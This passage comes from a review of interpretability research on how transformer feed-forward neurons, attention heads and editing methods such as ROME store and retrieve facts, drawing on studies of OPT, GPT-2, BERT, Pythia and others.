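The 768 entries that the paper calls neurons are coordinates of BERT's final layer, not feed-forward neurons. No activation function acts on these coordinates individually, so it isn't surprising that they did no better than random directions. The result therefore doesn't show that the patterns Geva and colleagues found are illusory, but it does make them weaker evidence, because that study used one collection of text and had no random directions for comparison. Top lists also show very few of the prefixes that activate a neuron. If a neuron fires on a tenth of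 100 million prefixes, the students saw 25 out of ten million.

### Neurons with exact triggers

Counting all of a neuron's activations, instead of only the strongest few, avoids this problem. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) did this in *Neurons in Large Language Models* for OPT, a family of ReLU models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion weights. Their text included encyclopaedia articles, code, mathematics and forum posts. They called a neuron a token detector if, for some group of one to five tokens, it fired at least 95% of the time when one of them appeared, and those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations. This tests a strict version of the triggering claim, in which a neuron fires almost always when its tokens appear and almost only then.

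The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, only about 0.2% of its roughly 2.4 million neurons. Most respond to variants of one word each, such as "school", "School" and "schools". A token detector responds to the current token regardless of what comes before it, so it is a poor example of sensitivity to context, though Voita and colleagues also found detectors for two- and three-token sequences.

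The "school" detector promotes "district", "girl" and "boy", roughly as a lookup table would, but it also suppresses "school" itself, which is odd for a memory. More than 80% of the token detectors have values that point away from their own triggers. They apparently help remove the current word from the stream so that the next one can take its place, much like the erasing neurons that Elhage and colleagues had seen signs of.

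The detectors in different layers mostly cover different tokens. In the largest model, no layer covers more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover over 10,000. Voita and colleagues compare the layers to an ensemble that divides up the work, rather than a sequence of steps. At least for these simple neurons, there is little sign that one layer's detectors build on those of the layer before.

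These findings all concern the lower half of the network, where many neurons never fired on 20 million tokens, including more than 70% of them in some layers of the largest model. These neurons may be useless, or they may respond to something too rare to appear in the sample. In the upper half, nearly every neuron fired at some point. Voita and colleagues suggest that the lower layers handle a limited number of word patterns and have enough neurons to use one for each, while the upper layers have far more concepts than neurons. If so, neurons are hardest to label in the upper layers, where Geva and colleagues found the semantic patterns.

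One model in the family, with 350 million weights, had no dead neurons and no similar concentration of triggers. It applies layer normalisation after each attention or feed-forward block, whereas the others apply it before. Whether neurons have clear triggers may therefore depend on a design choice with no obvious connection to knowledge.

Voita and colleagues also found neurons that respond to a token's position regardless of its content. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons each fire only within certain ranges of positions, and together their ranges cover all 2,048. These neurons have a clear trigger, but their values don't seem to favour any meaningful set of next words, so they don't appear to retrieve anything. They are the main reason Voita and colleagues doubt that feed-forward layers are simply key-value memories. Larger models track exact position less closely,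 so this objection may weaken with scale.

### Replacing neurons with learned features

If subroutines lie in superposition, single neurons are the wrong parts to label, so researchers have built tools to find better ones. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to express a model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Its training penalises it for using many directions at once, and each direction is a candidate feature. A transcoder is similar but imitates a whole feed-forward layer, predicting the layer's output from its input with many units, only a few of which are active at a time.

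*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) measures how much these tools improve on the original neurons. In one test, a language model reads passages where a feature fires, writes a description, and uses it to predict where the feature will fire in new text. In a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder features scored 0.78, transcoder features 0.79 and raw neurons 0.71. Neurons in a network with random weights scored 0.68.

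The paper stresses how small the gap is between neurons and autoencoders, but in this model the gap between trained and untrained neurons is even smaller. That second gap was wider in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, where trained neurons scored 0.75 for describability and untrained ones scored 0.66. A respectable describability score therefore does not show that a neuron has learned anything.

The neurons' score in Gemma rose to 0.77 when Ye and colleagues kept only the ten strongest activations at each position. But these activations, though easier to describe, accounted for only 16% of the variance in the layer's output, compared with 70% for the autoencoder.

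One of the researchers also judged 50 features of each kind by eye, without knowing where they came from, and found no clear pattern in 36 of the neurons, 35 of the autoencoder features and 23 of the transcoder features. Geva and colleagues had reported patterns for every neuron, but their students only needed three similar prefixes out of 25 to count a pattern. The number of neurons that count as readable depends heavily on how strict the criterion is, and a single annotator's judgments are weak evidence for these counts.

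The transcoder's features were also mostly different from the neurons. Only 6% of neurons had a near-identical counterpart in the transcoder, and 41% had no counterpart that was even loosely similar. Ye and colleagues could not tell whether the transcoder had separated mixtures that the neurons hold in superposition or had produced features that the layer doesn't use. This complicates the selectivity claim, because counting active neurons and counting active transcoder features would give different results for the same layer.

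### How many neurons fire, and how many the model needs

Estimates of how many neurons fire at once vary widely. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) found that about 3% of neurons fire on a typical input in T5-Base, a Google model trained to fill in missing stretches of text. Before training, the figure was about 50%. Larger models had a smaller percentage of active neurons, although wider layers had more active neurons in total. The active neurons also varied from input to input. In the first layer, 93.5% of neurons fired on less than a tenth of inputs, but every neuron fired on some.

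Control experiments by Li and colleagues weaken this evidence for selectivity. They trained an image classifier on pictures with completely random labels, and fewer than 10% of the neurons fired in any layer. A network could in principle handle that task by memorising each picture, so sparse firing might still reflect lookup. But activations also became sparse when they trained on an endless supply of random images with random labels, never repeating one, which left nothing to learn or memorise. They suspect that the training process itself pushes activations down. Sparse firing alone is therefore no evidence that a network stores patterns.

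Switching neurons off is a better test. In *Deja Vu*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran each input through OPT models with 30 to 175 billion weights and noted which neurons and attention heads produced the largest outputs. They then ran the same input again with only those parts. They could drop up to 95% of the neurons and 80% of the heads and still get similar predictions and task performance. The dropped parts were all missing at once, so they could not compensate for one another. However, OPT uses ReLU, so some of the dropped neurons already had an output of zero, and removing them changed nothing.

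The useful parts differed from input to input. Liu and colleagues could predict them accurately from a representation that included the current token's context, but not from the token alone. This is some of the best evidence from recordings for the triggering claim, although predicting which parts will be useful is not the same as describing what triggers them.

OPT's design is now old-fashioned. According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely adopted gated design in modern language models is SwiGLU, which Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral all use. A SwiGLU neuron has two reading vectors. It takes the dot product of each with the stream, passes one result through SiLU and multiplies it by the other, so that each neuron contains a gate of its own:

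FF(x) = (xW_up ⊙ SiLU(xW_gate))W_down

Here ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and the rows of W_down are the neurons' values. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes models with SiLU as inherently non-sparse, because SiLU has no flat region at zero.

In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) set the smallest activations at each layer to zero and measured the largest share they could remove while the model kept 99% of its accuracy on a set of standard tasks. For the Gemma 3 models, this share rose from 50% at 1 billion weights to 74% at 27 billion. The trend in other families was less regular, and the share varied considerably from task to task.

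| Model | Activation function | Measurement | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-layer Wikipedia model | ReLU | Fire on a typical input | 10–50% per layer |
| T5-Base | ReLU | Fire on a typical input | About 3% |
| OPT, 30 to 175 billion weights | ReLU | Suffice for similar predictions | As few as 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Smooth, gated | Suffice for 99% of accuracy | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Smooth, gated | Suffice for 99% of accuracy | 26% |

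A quarter of the neurons in Gemma 3 27B is still about 5,600 per layer, or 345,000 across all layers at every token position. Szatkowski and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound on how much a model can lose, since a rule fitted to each layer might remove more. But they also found that they could delete about half of the entries in the feed-forward layer's input vector, which are not switches. Some of the tolerance for deletion must therefore be general robustness to small errors, which a dense, distributed computation could also have.

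None of these studies finds larger modules, such as a part of the network for writing code. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, a 2022 project, looked for them by comparing OPT's activations on ten texts. In some layers, activations were similar across machine-learning papers and across pieces of code, but they showed little similarity across news articles. The project found no strong evidence either way. Similar texts contain similar words, so one would expect some similarity in almost any network.

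### One skill, three success rates

Some of the evidence for context-triggered routines comes from behaviour alone. One user asked GPT-3 to sort lists of five integers. It was right 28% of the time with a plain description of the task, 50% with ten worked examples added, and 76% with a prompt that had no examples but was written in the style of Python documentation.

The Python-style prompt contained no extra information about how to sort. The user concluded that GPT-3 had learned to sort short lists but that the other prompts didn't elicit the skill. If so, context triggers a routine, as the hypothesis predicts. The user left open whether the plain description triggered a different, worse method or a corrupted version of the same one.

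In reply, nostalgebraist doubted that GPT-3 had a sorting routine for a prompt to unlock. On this view, a transformer first learns the regularities of text, such as grammar, and uses them to store a vast amount of training text in compressed form. Given a prompt, it blends the many stored texts that the prompt resembles, so that superficial details cancel out and deeper patterns add up. GPT-3 would then hold traces of many programming tutorials that show a short list before and after sorting, and a prompt that reads like Python documentation would resemble them more closely. nostalgebraist's evidence was that GPT-3's sorting worked or failed depending on the style of the prompt, while its grammar hardly ever failed, which suggests a real mechanism for grammar.

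Both readings explain the three percentages, but simple recall and luck do not. A random ordering of five different numbers is right once in 120 tries on average. If the numbers run from 0 to 99, there are about nine billion possible lists, far too many for GPT-3 to have seen each one. The memory account therefore needs some computation as well, and nostalgebraist allows for this, mentioning a learned comparison of small numbers. If the model contains parts that compare numbers and run when a list appears, the two accounts differ less.

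The two accounts still make different predictions. A sorting routine should work on unusual lists, such as invented words to be put in alphabetical order, while a blend of tutorials should fail as the lists become less like those in the tutorials. Length is a less decisive test, because a routine in a network with a fixed number of layers would also have a length limit. The memory account also predicts many small contributions inside the model. Geva and colleagues recorded hundreds of active neurons, which fits that prediction but also fits a few subroutines spread over many neurons. nostalgebraist called the account speculative, and the sorting test was informal.

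### Firing without causing

A neuron that fires only when a text mentions George Eliot might store her birthplace, or it might help remove her name from the residual stream, as most token detectors in OPT do for their tokens. The recording would look the same in both cases. A neuron with no describable trigger could be essential to the model's answer.

Ye and colleagues' benchmark shows that describing features well does not guarantee control over a model's answers. In one test, researchers try to change one attribute of an entity, such as the capital of Japan, by altering the features that seem to represent it. The edits succeeded about 1% of the time or less for neurons, autoencoders and transcoders, even though descriptions of the same kinds of features had scored between 0.7 and 0.8. The features may not have carried the attribute, or other parts of the model may have supplied it as well.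 To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter has to intervene on chosen neurons and check which answers change.

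## Disabling and editing the neurons that seem to hold facts

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues looked for neurons that hold particular facts and switched them off. They used BERT-base, a small version of BERT with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. BERT fills in blanks instead of continuing a text, so their prompts were sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They covered 27,738 facts and phrased each in several ways.

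To find the neurons that contribute to predicting "Dublin", Dai and colleagues took one neuron at a time and raised its activation at the blank from zero to its normal value in 20 steps. At each step they calculated the gradient, which is how fast the probability of "Dublin" changes with the activation. The average gradient times the neuron's normal activation estimates how much of the probability depends on that neuron. They kept the neurons whose estimates were at least a fifth of the highest, then discarded any that did not recur across most phrasings of the same fact, since those were probably responding to the wording.

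"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" identified an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, mostly in the top layers. It adjusted the cutoff for each relation (such as "capital of") until the average fell between two and five, so the low number is not a finding. The interventions are more informative. Setting the neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen by how strongly they fired lowered the probability by only 1.5%. Two facts with different relations shared almost no knowledge neurons, but two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 on average. Some of the neurons found for a fact about Ireland's capital may therefore be involved in the "capital of" relation in general, rather than in that specific fact.

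Text from the web gave some evidence about what triggers the knowledge neurons. Across all the facts, their average activation was 0.485 on passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer (Ireland and Dublin, for example), with the answer blanked out. It was 0.019 on passages selected only for mentioning the subject, with a random word blanked out. This gap could reflect a sharp trigger, but the model also had little reason to predict the fact's answer in the second case. A neuron that fires whenever the model is about to answer "Dublin", regardless of what in the text led to that answer, would show a similar gap. One would expect to find such neurons in the top layers at the blank.

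The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was sceptical of the first version of the paper. In that version, removing about six neurons cut the probability of the correct answer by 40%, which left much of the model's knowledge of the fact intact. Christiano added that even if the model had lost the fact completely, this would not show that the neurons contained it, because damage to a small part can break a mechanism that lies mostly elsewhere.

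Christiano also thought the paper had barely tested what else these neurons do. Removing them lowered the probability of other correct answers by 0.4%, which the paper described as almost no change. He considered this a large drop for removing about 0.02% of the neurons, since the model was trained to tolerate the random loss of far more. He thought the neurons matter more for this fact than for a typical input, but may well do other things too.

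The evidence for swapping facts was even weaker. The method subtracts the old answer's vector from the neurons' values and adds the new answer's vector. Christiano pointed out that doing this at almost any active neuron should push the prediction at least roughly in the right direction. The paper's first version gave only three examples, and in all of them the edit replaced a wrong answer with the correct one, which was probably already among the model's likely predictions.

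The revised version has a better test, with randomly chosen new answers of the right type. Editing the selected neurons made the new answer the model's top prediction 34.4% of the time, and the same edit to random neurons never did. So the choice of neurons matters, but the edit still failed about two times in three.

### Tracing and rewriting a fact in GPT-2

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion weights that reads text from left to right. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs.

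In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the experimenters save every internal vector. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors for "Space Needle", and the model usually gets the answer wrong. In the last run, they corrupt the input in the same way but put back one saved vector, at one position and layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector carried enough information about the subject to restore the answer.

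Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention contributions recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more in the upper layers, at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues also restored a low-layer vector but kept the later feed-forward outputs at that token corrupted. The restored vector then lost its effect, so it depends on the feed-forward layers above it to produce the answer.

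They concluded that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention heads in higher layers copy the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any fact could be stored equally well in any of these middle layers. To test this, they tried to write a new fact into a single layer.

Their method is called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It treats the matrix W, which turns a layer's neuron activations into its output, as a memory that links one vector to another. (The "key" here is the activation pattern of the whole layer, not one neuron's reading vector.) To move the Space Needle to Paris, the experimenters need two vectors:

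- k\*, the layer's activation pattern at the end of "Space Needle", averaged over 50 short random pieces of preceding text.
- v\*, a layer output that makes the model answer "Paris". They find it by optimisation, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a".

The new matrix is then

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C records which neurons tend to be active together in Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. Of all the matrices that do this, Ŵ disturbs the other stored pairs least.

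Suppose a layer has three neurons, k\* is (2, 1, 0), and C has no effect. The edit adds two-fifths of the difference between the Paris output and the Seattle output to the first neuron's value, one-fifth to the second's, and nothing to the third's. For the Space Needle, the changes add up to 2 × 2/5 + 1 × 1/5 = 1, the full difference. A landmark with the pattern (0, 1, 2) receives a fifth of the change by accident, and one with the pattern (0, 0, 3) receives none.

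Meng and colleagues tested the edit on 7,500 false statements. They counted how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, how often it still did so when the prompt was rephrased, and how often it kept the correct answers for similar subjects. They also adapted the knowledge-neuron edit to GPT-2 XL for comparison.

| Edit | New answer preferred | After rephrasing | Similar subjects unaffected |
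|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The knowledge-neuron edit had little effect. ROME generalised to text that did not resemble the original statement. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model continued "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie, who" by crediting him with the first vaccine. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, which agrees with the tracing results.

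This supports the claim about content better than the BERT experiments do, since changing one layer's weights changed the model's output about one subject. It doesn't support selectivity among neurons. The edit changes the value of nearly every neuron in the layer, each by a different amount, so it would work just as well if the original fact were spread over thousands of them.

### What the question adds

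Tracing shows where information about the subject matters, but not how the model selects one fact from all those it can recall about that subject. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this step in GPT-2 XL and in GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion weights. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by".

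They first stopped the last position from reading some earlier positions, by setting the relevant attention scores to minus infinity over a band of neighbouring layers. Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35 to 45%, and the layers where this mattered most were lower. The last position therefore collects the relation ("is owned by") first, then information about the subject.

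By then the subject's last token holds a lot of information. Geva and colleagues scored its vector against the vocabulary, as if it came from the final layer, and took the top 50 tokens. For "Iron Man" these included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger" and "Stark". After they removed common words, close to half of the tokens in the upper layers also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Cancelling the early feed-forward layers at that position reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%.

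At the last position, attention then picks out the answer. In 68.2% of prompts, the attention output of at least one layer had the model's eventual answer as its top token. Feed-forward layers did the same for 31.3% of prompts. In the subject's vector, the answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that scoring a middle-layer vector against the vocabulary is only an approximation, but the attention-blocking experiments don't depend on it and suggest the same order of events.

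This differs from the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which "George Eliot" and "born in" together trigger "Nuneaton". When a prompt begins with the subject, the feed-forward layers at "Eliot" cannot respond to "born in", because those words come later. They have to retrieve facts about Eliot in response to the name alone, and most of those facts go unused.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

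In GPT-2 XL, the tracing and editing results agreed when averaged over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they also agreed for individual facts. If tracing finds the layer that stores a particular fact, editing that fact should work better in layers with a strong tracing signal.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one in nine different layers. In layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in this model, the correlation between tracing signal and editing success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the range of layers that people normally edit, yet edits within that range still worked. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing signal raised this only to 94.8%.

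Part of this result may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average success score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more variation for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

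An edit in one layer may be able to override information that the model accumulates in several others. On this view, many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. Tracing may still correctly show where information about the subject travels, but a successful edit doesn't confirm that the original fact was stored in the edited layer. This removes one of the main pieces of evidence that facts are stored in the middle feed-forward layers.

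Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, went further and disputed that these layers store knowledge at all. They applied the knowledge-neuron method to grammar, testing the choice between singular "this" or "that" and plural "these" or "those". In BERT, the method found one neuron for the singular and one for the plural. The method identified the plural neuron for every noun tested with "these" or "those". Silencing that neuron made other plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely, but also "scattered", which tends to go with plural nouns but can go with singular ones.

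The grammar neurons were as localised as the neurons for facts and lay in the same top layers. Silencing them changed the model's choice between singular and plural forms in at most 5.2% of cases. They fit the hypothesis because they have a recognisable trigger and a measurable effect, but they supply a statistical pattern of English rather than a fact. If the same method finds them just as easily, then finding neurons for facts is weak evidence that it has located stored knowledge.

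Niu and colleagues also introduced two tests of ROME edits, one that reverses the edited fact and one that uses a synonym. After an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

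The Rome test is rather harsh, since Rome really is the capital of Italy and the edit didn't change that fact. Meng and colleagues had already said that their edits work in only one direction. The hypothesis doesn't require the model's memory to be reversible either, because a library can consist of one-way associations. The toothache example is more damaging, since it suggests that the edit attached the new answer to a word rather than to the condition it names. An artificial edit can't settle whether facts learned in training are equally brittle.

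### Fifteen hundred athletes

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work out exactly how neurons look up a fact. They chose a simple task for Pythia 2.8B, a 32-layer model. The model had to complete prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with baseball, basketball or football for 1,500 athletes.

The broad outline matched the earlier work. Heads in layers 0 and 1 move the first name to the surname's position. Feed-forward layers 2 to 6 turn the combined name into a representation of the sport, and heads in the middle and upper layers move it to the end of the prompt. For two-token names, the team could read the sport from the output of those five layers with 86% accuracy, even after removing everything else from the lookup stage. The lookup depended only on the name, not on the text before it.

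The researchers next tried to explain the five layers neuron by neuron. Their simplest idea was that certain neurons each detect a combination such as "Michael" and "Jordan", like the Paris neuron in the earlier example, and directly output every fact the model has stored about that person. Several neurons could jointly handle one name, and each could also handle many others.

This idea led to three predictions, and all of them failed. First, the neurons should work in parallel, but performance dropped when the team cut the connections between the five layers. Second, the same neurons should matter for every fact about a person, but across nine facts about Michael Jordan, different facts depended on mostly different neurons. Third, the neurons should do the combining themselves. The team measured how much more a neuron responded to the full name than its separate responses to "Michael" and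 "Jordan" would predict. In a typical neuron that affected the answer, the activation function produced only about 23% of this extra response. The rest was already in the neuron's input, so earlier neurons had done most of the combining.

The team then turned to an idea it called "hash and lookup". A hash function turns each input into a scrambled code, so that similar inputs get unrelated codes. If the idea was right, the early layers would scramble every full name this way, even names the model had never seen, and the later layers would match the codes of known athletes to their sports.

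Scrambling would help a neuron distinguish real players' names from other combinations of the same first names and surnames. Suppose a "basketball" neuron adds a score for the first name to a score for the surname and fires when the total passes a threshold. If it fires for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, it must also fire for at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The two invented names use the same four scores as the real ones, so their totals can't both stay below the threshold. Once each full name has its own code, the neuron can respond to the two real players alone.

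In the third post of the series, Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes three tests of this idea:

- If the early layers only scramble, nobody should be able to read the sport from their output. In fact, a simple classifier predicted it better and better from one layer to the next, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5.
- Pure scrambling should treat all names alike, but the feed-forward layers produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, even in layer 1.
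- Scrambling should destroy the additive relationship between names that share a part. The layers' outputs did this, typically going 60 to 70% of the way to removing it completely.

The strict version of the idea is therefore false. The team did not rule out a looser version, in which early layers scramble names and also begin to identify the sport, but found it very hard to test.

One neuron in layer 5 did look like an entry in a library. It fired more for baseball players than for other athletes, and removing it raised the model's average loss (its prediction error) on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it was partly amplifying a "baseball" signal already in the residual stream. It also wasn't exclusive to baseball, since on Wikipedia text it fired for the word "External" in "External links".

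Nanda and colleagues think the task explains much of the difficulty. Knowing Tim Duncan's sport doesn't help with George Brett's, so the model has to memorise each athlete separately. Training can fit such a list in countless ways, and nothing favours one that a person could understand. They also trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of numbers, and these were no easier to interpret. They recommend treating the early feed-forward layers as a lookup table, without trying to explain its inner workings, and studying how later layers use its output. In a later review, Nanda called the results fairly negative.

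A reader suggested retraining the model to change one athlete's sport and then checking which weights had changed. Nanda replied that this would not show whether the retraining had changed the stored fact or added a new fact in another layer that cancels the old one. The ROME edits have the same weakness.

This result partly supports the hypothesis. The five layers retrieve learned content, and a recognisable part of the context triggers them, but nobody has managed to divide them into separate routines for separate athletes. The study covers only one kind of fact and three sports, but these conditions should have made such routines easier to find.

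### Facts in attention heads

The heads that extract an answer may also store part of it. For each case of extraction, Geva and colleagues checked whether a head's own weights linked a word of the subject to the answer, without the feed-forward layers. They found at least one such head in 30.2% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. The links in GPT-2 XL were spread over 150 heads, some of which held hundreds of them.

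*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) divides the attention heads involved in recalling facts into three types. In a prompt about the sport someone plays, subject heads attend to the person's name and add facts about the person. Relation heads attend to "plays the sport of" and add the names of many sports. Mixed heads attend to both parts and add both kinds of information. These contributions add up, so basketball can score highest for Michael Jordan, with support both as a fact about him and as a sport.

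This kind of selection doesn't need a gate. The subject heads also run when the question asks for something else, and then they add irrelevant facts, which *Summing Up the Facts* calls misfiring. The question makes the right answer score higher than these facts but doesn't stop the heads from supplying them, which is weaker control than the hypothesis proposes.

How much attention contributes to recall may also depend on the model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more to recall at the subject's last token than feed-forward layers do, the reverse of what Meng and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL. Qwen's early heads may matter because they assemble the subject's name, as early heads do in Pythia, rather than because they store facts. A model that can't put "Michael" and "Jordan" together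 can't look the player up, wherever it keeps the information.

Some researchers have stopped looking for a single location. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Yao and colleagues removed connections between components instead of the components themselves. They found "knowledge circuits" of attention heads and feed-forward layers that work together for facts, language and common sense. If facts depend on such circuits, a subroutine for recalling a fact would have to include attention heads as well as neurons, across several layers.

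### Layers that help one task and hurt another

In *More Than Memory*, Yang (2026) found that weakening a feed-forward layer often improves a model's answers. If the layer were simply a store, weakening it should remove useful information or make no difference. Yang multiplied the output of one feed-forward layer at a time by a factor between 0 and 2. The model had to find an answer within a text of about 8,000 tokens. In the literal version of the task, the question shared words with the relevant passage; in the semantic version, it shared hardly any, so the model had to match by meaning.

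Yang measured the gap between the scores of the correct answer and its best competitor. A layer is a "suppressor" if removing it widens the gap and doubling it narrows the gap, and an "amplifier" if the opposite holds. It is "calibrated" if both changes narrow the gap. The remaining layers had weak or mixed effects.

| Model | Layers | Opposite effects in the two tasks | Final layer, literal | Final layer, semantic |
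|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 3 | Suppressor | Suppressor |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 24 | 7 | Suppressor | Calibrated |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4 | Suppressor | Suppressor |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 6 | Suppressor | Suppressor |

Of the 100 layers, 60 changed category between the two tasks, but some of these only moved into or out of the weak group. The table's third column counts only full reversals, the 20 layers where cutting the layer to a quarter of its strength clearly helped in one task and clearly hurt in the other. In layer 15 of Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the cut hurt literal retrieval and helped semantic retrieval.

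Yang also calculated the dot product of each layer's output with the gradient of the score gap, which shows whether a slightly stronger output would help. It was negative for 34 of 35 suppressors and positive for all 18 amplifiers. Some agreement is expected, because the dot product is the slope of the same curve that defines the categories. The dot product is more useful for quickly predicting the effect of weakening a layer. On questions about real documents from the LongBench benchmark, it explained about 79% of the variation in that effect in both Qwen models.

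Yang then chose three suppressor layers using one set of LongBench questions and halved their output on another set. The gap widened by 3.01 on average, compared with 0.13 for randomly chosen layers. But not every layer kept its role on the new questions. In Qwen3.5-9B, removing the final layer now helped, as did doubling it.

The answers in these tasks were in the prompt, so the experiments test how feed-forward layers affect reading rather than the recall of facts from training. They also change the strength of a whole layer at once, although it contains thousands of neurons. If different subroutines in a layer respond to literal and semantic questions, the layer as a whole could help with one type and hurt with the other. The same could happen in a dense layer whose neurons all take part in both tasks, so these experiments cannot distinguish the two explanations.

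## How components switch one another on and off

Attention heads are better suited than whole layers to testing whether one component switches on another. A head's attention weights show whether it has found anything to read, and experimenters can trace which earlier components changed those weights. Changing the strength of a whole layer, as Yang did, cannot show whether an earlier component had switched on part of that layer.

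### How one head sets up another

The best-understood case of activation involves two heads in different layers. Elhage and colleagues found it in transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, and called the second head an induction head. Suppose a text contains the name "Dorothea Brooke", with one token for each word, and the model later reaches "Dorothea" again.

1. At "Brooke", a head in the first layer reads the token just before it. This previous-token head adds a vector to the stream that marks "Brooke" as coming after "Dorothea".
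2. At the second "Dorothea", an induction head in the second layer compares the current token with the marks at earlier positions. The mark at "Brooke" matches, so the head reads mostly from there.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies what it reads, which makes "Brooke" more likely as the next word.

If "Dorothea" hasn't appeared before, no mark matches. The induction head then reads from the first token of the text, where there is little to copy, and adds almost nothing. The pair also works on repeated sequences of random tokens, so it doesn't depend on common English word sequences.

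A single layer can't do this because a head's score for a position depends only on the stream at that position and at the current one. Without the mark, nothing at "Brooke" records what came before it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this by changing the architecture so that each head could blend the vector it matches against at one position with the vector from the position before, which replaces the work of the previous-token head. Ordinary one-layer models had never become much better at predicting late tokens in a text than early ones, but one-layer models with this change did.

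In ordinary models with two or more layers, this improvement appears abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads form during the same period. Removing the induction heads from small models without feed-forward layers eliminated nearly all of the improvement. Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on their largest models and relied mainly on correlations for them.

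Induction heads are good evidence for coupling, since the second head in the pair does almost nothing until the first has supplied something to match. But the pair applies the same rule to any two tokens, so its behavior isn't evidence that the model is retrieving knowledge. Elhage and colleagues compared the pair to a computer program running an algorithm, and contrasted it with the lookup tables of skip-trigrams in one-layer models. They also judged that most heads in their two-layer model were not substantially coupled with any other head and worked roughly like a larger collection of skip-trigrams.

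In a model with 13 billion weights, some heads that copy random sequences can also match words by meaning. Olsson and colleagues describe one that reads from the corresponding word in an earlier sentence in another language. This suggested that induction heads might explain few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads. Averaging a function-vector head's output over many prompts that demonstrate one task gives a "function vector". If experimenters insert this average into a run whose examples have scrambled answers, the model becomes more likely to answer correctly. Yin and Steinhardt removed heads from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Removing function-vector heads badly damaged few-shot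 accuracy. In models above a billion weights, removing only the induction heads that did not also score highly as function-vector heads did about as little damage as removing random heads.

Many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training. Induction heads remained more important than function-vector heads for the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, which compares early and late tokens.

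Function vectors resemble the hypothesized triggers more closely than induction heads do, since a single vector taken from the context can make the model perform a particular task. But the function-vector experiments identify the heads that send the signal, and provide much less evidence about which later components respond to it.

### Steering a head away from a name

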